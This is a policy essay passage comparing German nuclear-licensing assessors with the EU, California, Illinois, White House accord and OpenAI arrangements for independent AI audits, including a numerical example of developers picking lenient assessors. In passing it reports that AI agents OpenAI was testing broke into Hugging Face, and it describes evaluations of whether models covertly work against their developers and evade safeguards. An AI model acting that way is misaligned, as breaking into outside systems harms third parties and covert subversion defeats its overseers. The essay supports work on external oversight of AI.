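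## What the German model implies for private assessors of AI

Governments that want outsiders to check artificial intelligence have the same problem German ministries had with reactors. In both cases, most people who understand the technology work for the companies that build it or for a few specialist organisations. By December 2026 the European Union, California and Illinois had passed laws on private AI assessors, and the largest American developers had promised to admit some assessors voluntarily. Under nearly all of these arrangements the developer chooses its own assessor, which German nuclear law does not allow licence applicants to do.

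### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 relies on notified bodies, the kind of organisation that certifies medical devices, for only a minority of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act as passed, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) needs a notified body if the AI is part of a product that already requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices. It also needs one for certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless it has fully applied official European standards. Providers assess their own systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams.

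The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The provider can choose any suitable notified body and pays its fee. With a favourable certificate, it can sell throughout the single market without an official's approval. In these respects, the procedure is the same as the one PIP used for its implants. But the Act gives the assessor stronger powers than TÜV Rheinland had. A notified body can see the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. A provider must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies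 inform each other of refusals. This makes it harder to try a second assessor after the first has refused, but a provider can still start with one it expects to be lenient.

The AI Act departs from the medical device model in two places. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and can demand access to it. This closely resembles section 20 of the Atomic Energy Act, except that the Commission uses the power to investigate models rather than to approve them before release. The AI Act also has no counterpart to section 21 that would let the Commission charge the developer for the experts' work.

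The TÜVs already sell AI services. In 2023 several of them founded a joint company, the TÜV AI.Lab, to develop test methods for AI. They also certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers a company's procedures, not the behaviour of any particular model. The client orders and pays for it, so a TÜV has the same incentives here as when it certifies medical devices, rather than those it has when it assesses reactors.

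### California's voluntary assessors

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk (signed text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

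According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI systems, with a legal minimum and a more demanding safety level. The signed law has no such commission. The agency will set criteria for the auditors, who will propose their own methods and measures. The state thus accredits the assessor, as Germany's DAkkS does, and does not judge the AI system.

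An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company. Developers have an incentive to hire one mainly because an audit can help them in court. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit under the state's criteria is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, so the plaintiff can bring another expert to dispute it. The new laws offer few other openings for a rival opinion.

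A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text. From January 2029 only registered auditors may offer audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law, and they have to follow these rules:

- An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one.
- It may not evaluate a system or control that it designed or operated for the client.
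- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.
- Its report must describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in its access.

The last rule would have helped in the dispute over Isar 2. The rule against evaluating one's own work covers systems the auditor built but not its earlier audits. An auditor could therefore approve the same client's controls for twenty years and end up, like a long-serving TÜV, reviewing its own earlier judgments.

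The legislature also weakened a rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer within days of finishing. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

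### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the central audit duty from the enacted law, and its wording is the same as the bill's.

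The duty applies to companies that had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must retain a third party every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The developer writes this framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak framework. A TÜV assesses a reactor against the state of science and technology, which the operator does not define.

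The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. Developers have good reason to protect the files of a powerful model, since a thief could run the model, but restricting notes makes it difficult to reconstruct later why an auditor was satisfied.

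Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but only with the redactions the law permits. Another clause keeps unredacted reports confidential if the state holds them, so officials may sometimes see the full text. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the attorney general can enforce the law, but private citizens cannot sue under it. The law does not require the state to approve the model, whereas German officials receive the full expert opinion before they grant a licence.

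### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The companies promised four layers of control, in which they would monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside assessor and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the assessor is "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

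The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no technical standards for the audits, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor either. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for *Fortune*, Avani Desai (2026) described a "giant loophole" in the deal, which the magazine summarised as "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because she heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, but the accord does leave the question open.

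After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards they are meant to audit against are due.

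The board committee receives the auditor's report and must make sure the company fixes the problems. An independent committee may be strict, but its members owe their duties to the company. If they and the auditor agree to tolerate a risk, the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule them. The accord does acknowledge that it might one day make sense to turn its steps into law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

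In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

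- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks at alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and at monitoring, both in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

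Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

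These terms give the assessors more freedom to publish than the German expert had at Brunsbüttel, but less access than any TÜV has. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

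OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even if all this is true, the access still falls short of what Altman promised, and OpenAI, the company being assessed, decides how much access the assessors get.

The scope of an assessment matters as much as the assessor's access. Apollo is testing four claims, such as that training did not reward subversion, which complement the safety cases OpenAI makes for its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Testing a claim is useful and gives outsiders something definite to dispute, but a danger about which the company makes no claim can easily fall outside the assessment. The critics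 at Gorleben looked for such omissions, and a German ministry can put its own questions to the expert.

### The arrangements side by side

The first row of the table describes the German nuclear arrangement. Anthropic has no separate row because it made the same kind of pledge as OpenAI.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who decides | Can a rival opinion be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
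| German nuclear plant | State ministry | Ministry, which recovers reasonable costs from the operator | Ministry | Legal right to enter and demand information | Ministry, subject to federal instruction and the courts | Yes, in the hearing on major licences and in court |
| EU notified body | Provider | Provider | The AI Act | Data and tests, the model itself as a last resort | Notified body, through its certificate | No hearing; the provider can appeal |
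| California IVO | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | Developer and IVO | By agreement | Nobody has to approve the system | Yes, if a case reaches court |
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | The Act, applied to the developer's own framework | All reasonably necessary materials, on the developer's security terms | No official approval; the attorney general enforces | No hearing; the public sees a redacted report |
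| White House accord | Company | Company | Company and auditor | By agreement | Board committee | No |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | OpenAI and the assessor | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI | Assessors may publish, with redactions |

American lawmakers have focused more on how the assessor is paid than on who chooses it. California's SB 813 and the Illinois bill both let the developer pay but forbid payment that depends on the result. This prevents the crudest form of influence, but an auditor with a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. The allegations over the Brumadinho dam concern pressure to keep a contract, not a fee that depended on the result.

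At a California hearing, a supporter of AB 1405 compared AI audits with financial audits, which the audited company also pays for, according to Citizen Portal. METR, a non-profit, has traditionally refused payment from the developers it evaluates but accepted free use of their models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits provided by OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

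METR also did this work with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, which is like checking a reactor with the operator's own computer code. An AI assessor that uses the developer's model to read thousands of logs may inherit that model's blind spots, regardless of who pays for the credits.

An assessor can depend on a developer for permission to publish as well as for money. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of its report, so readers can discount the findings as they see fit, but they cannot know what METR would have written if it had not needed approval.

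### One developer and three assessors

An invented example shows what changes when an authority chooses the assessor. Three assessors are qualified to examine new models. All are honest and each charges two million dollars, but they differ in how much evidence they want before approving a model. Of every 100 models, ten have a serious defect.

| Assessor | Defective models it stops (of 10) | Sound models it delays (of 90) |
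|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 18 |
| Moderate | 6 | 9 |
| Lenient | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a delay costs the developer 100 million dollars. A developer that sincerely believes its model is sound expects a 20 per cent chance of delay from the strict assessor, so its average cost is 20 million, compared with about 3.3 million under the lenient assessor. Both charge the same fee, so even an honest developer saves nearly 17 million on average by choosing the lenient assessor. If all developers do this, only three of the ten defective models are stopped, and the strict assessor gets no work and has to relax its standards or close.

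The result is worse if a developer can go from one assessor to the next until one approves, because a defective model is then stopped only if all three object. If they judge independently, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16 per cent, so on average fewer than two of the ten are stopped. The EU's rules on repeated applications address this. The audit section of the Illinois bill has no rule on changing auditors, and the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report.

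Suppose an authority appoints the assessor, pays the two million and bills the developer. The developer pays the same for the assessment but no longer has a say in who does it. If the authority picks assessors at random, they stop six of the ten defective models on average and delay ten sound ones. If it always appoints the strict one, they stop nine and delay 18. Compared with the lenient assessor, the strict one stops six more defective models but delays 15 more sound ones, at a cost of 1.5 billion dollars. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a defective model would do. In Germany, a minister who answers to parliament makes that kind of judgement.

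An authority may also choose a lenient assessor if its government wants the country's companies to release models quickly, and the result is then the same as in the open market. The Bavarian ministry's use of TÜV SÜD in 2022 shows how an authority can become a client that wants a particular answer. Drawing lots among qualified assessors would stop officials from favouring a lenient one, but it would also stop them from matching the assessor to the problem.

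A developer that commissions an assessment may be able to end the contract and keep an unfavourable draft to itself. If an authority commissions the assessment, it receives the draft directly. The developer can then pay a more lenient assessor to contradict the draft, critics can submit their own opinion, and the authority has to explain which assessment it accepts.

There is some experimental evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the usual arrangement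 often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new arrangement reported much more honestly, and their plants cut pollution.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the appointment from that of the repeated measurements. Repeating a measurement is also easier at a chimney than with an AI model, where two competent teams may disagree on what to measure.

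### Objections to copying the German system

AI has no settled technical rules, but an authority can appoint experts before such rules are complete. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register of auditors was premature because nobody had objective standards for judging their quality. She feared that it would produce questionable audits and distrust. The German associations, however, inspected boilers for more than a decade before they had binding principles for testing materials, and the Constitutional Court accepted a legal standard that changes as science advances.

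Bennett is right that an opinion without a written standard is hard for outsiders to check. Until standards exist, assessors should report which tests they ran, what they found and what they could not examine, and avoid general verdicts such as "safe". It also matters who writes the standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers the company's own experience as a guide. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is indispensable, but it would be unwise to let their companies make the final decisions.

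**There are too few qualified assessors.** METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, investigated the Hugging Face attack and now works inside OpenAI. If an authority appointed METR to examine OpenAI's next model, METR would have to judge matters on which it had already reported, as a TÜV does after many years at one plant. Apollo's six people for four months amount to two person-years, a small fraction of the yearly effort for a single German reactor, although Apollo is only one of four assessors at OpenAI.

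Appointment by an authority would not quickly create experts. Illinois has left about a year and a half to train them before its audits begin, and the six signatories of the accord are all looking for auditors in the same month. An authority could remedy this by making framework agreements with several AI assessors, like those with the TÜVs, and recovering the cost from developers. That would also give strict assessors an income that does not depend on pleasing a developer.

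German licensing would be too slow for AI. ANF waited more than four years for its licence at Lingen, and an AI model could be obsolete by then. Assessment methods age too, and Krywko puts this problem at the centre of the debate about frontier AI in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

German supervision of running plants is a better precedent than licensing, because the general expert already knew the plant when something went wrong. An assessor inside an AI company could work the same way if a public authority appointed it and received its reports. But quick assessments have drawbacks, as the dispute over TÜV SÜD's letter on Isar 2 showed.

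The hardest objection to answer is that the authorities are too small. Even the German ministries are struggling to keep officials who can challenge an expert opinion. California's Government Operations Agency will have to judge whether an auditor is competent, and Illinois has given its AI reports to an emergency management agency. If officials sign whatever the assessor writes, the assessor in effect makes the decision but, unlike a minister, is not responsible to parliament.

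An authority with a small staff can still choose an assessor by lot, ask for the full report, and compare two opinions on the same question, all of which take less expertise than repeating the tests. Illinois could start by having its agency, rather than the developer, select the annual auditor from a list and bill the developer, while leaving the rest of the audit duty as it is. The state would still need a few people who can tell when an opinion has left something out. It would probably have to pay them far more than German nuclear officials earn, since AI companies want to hire the same people.
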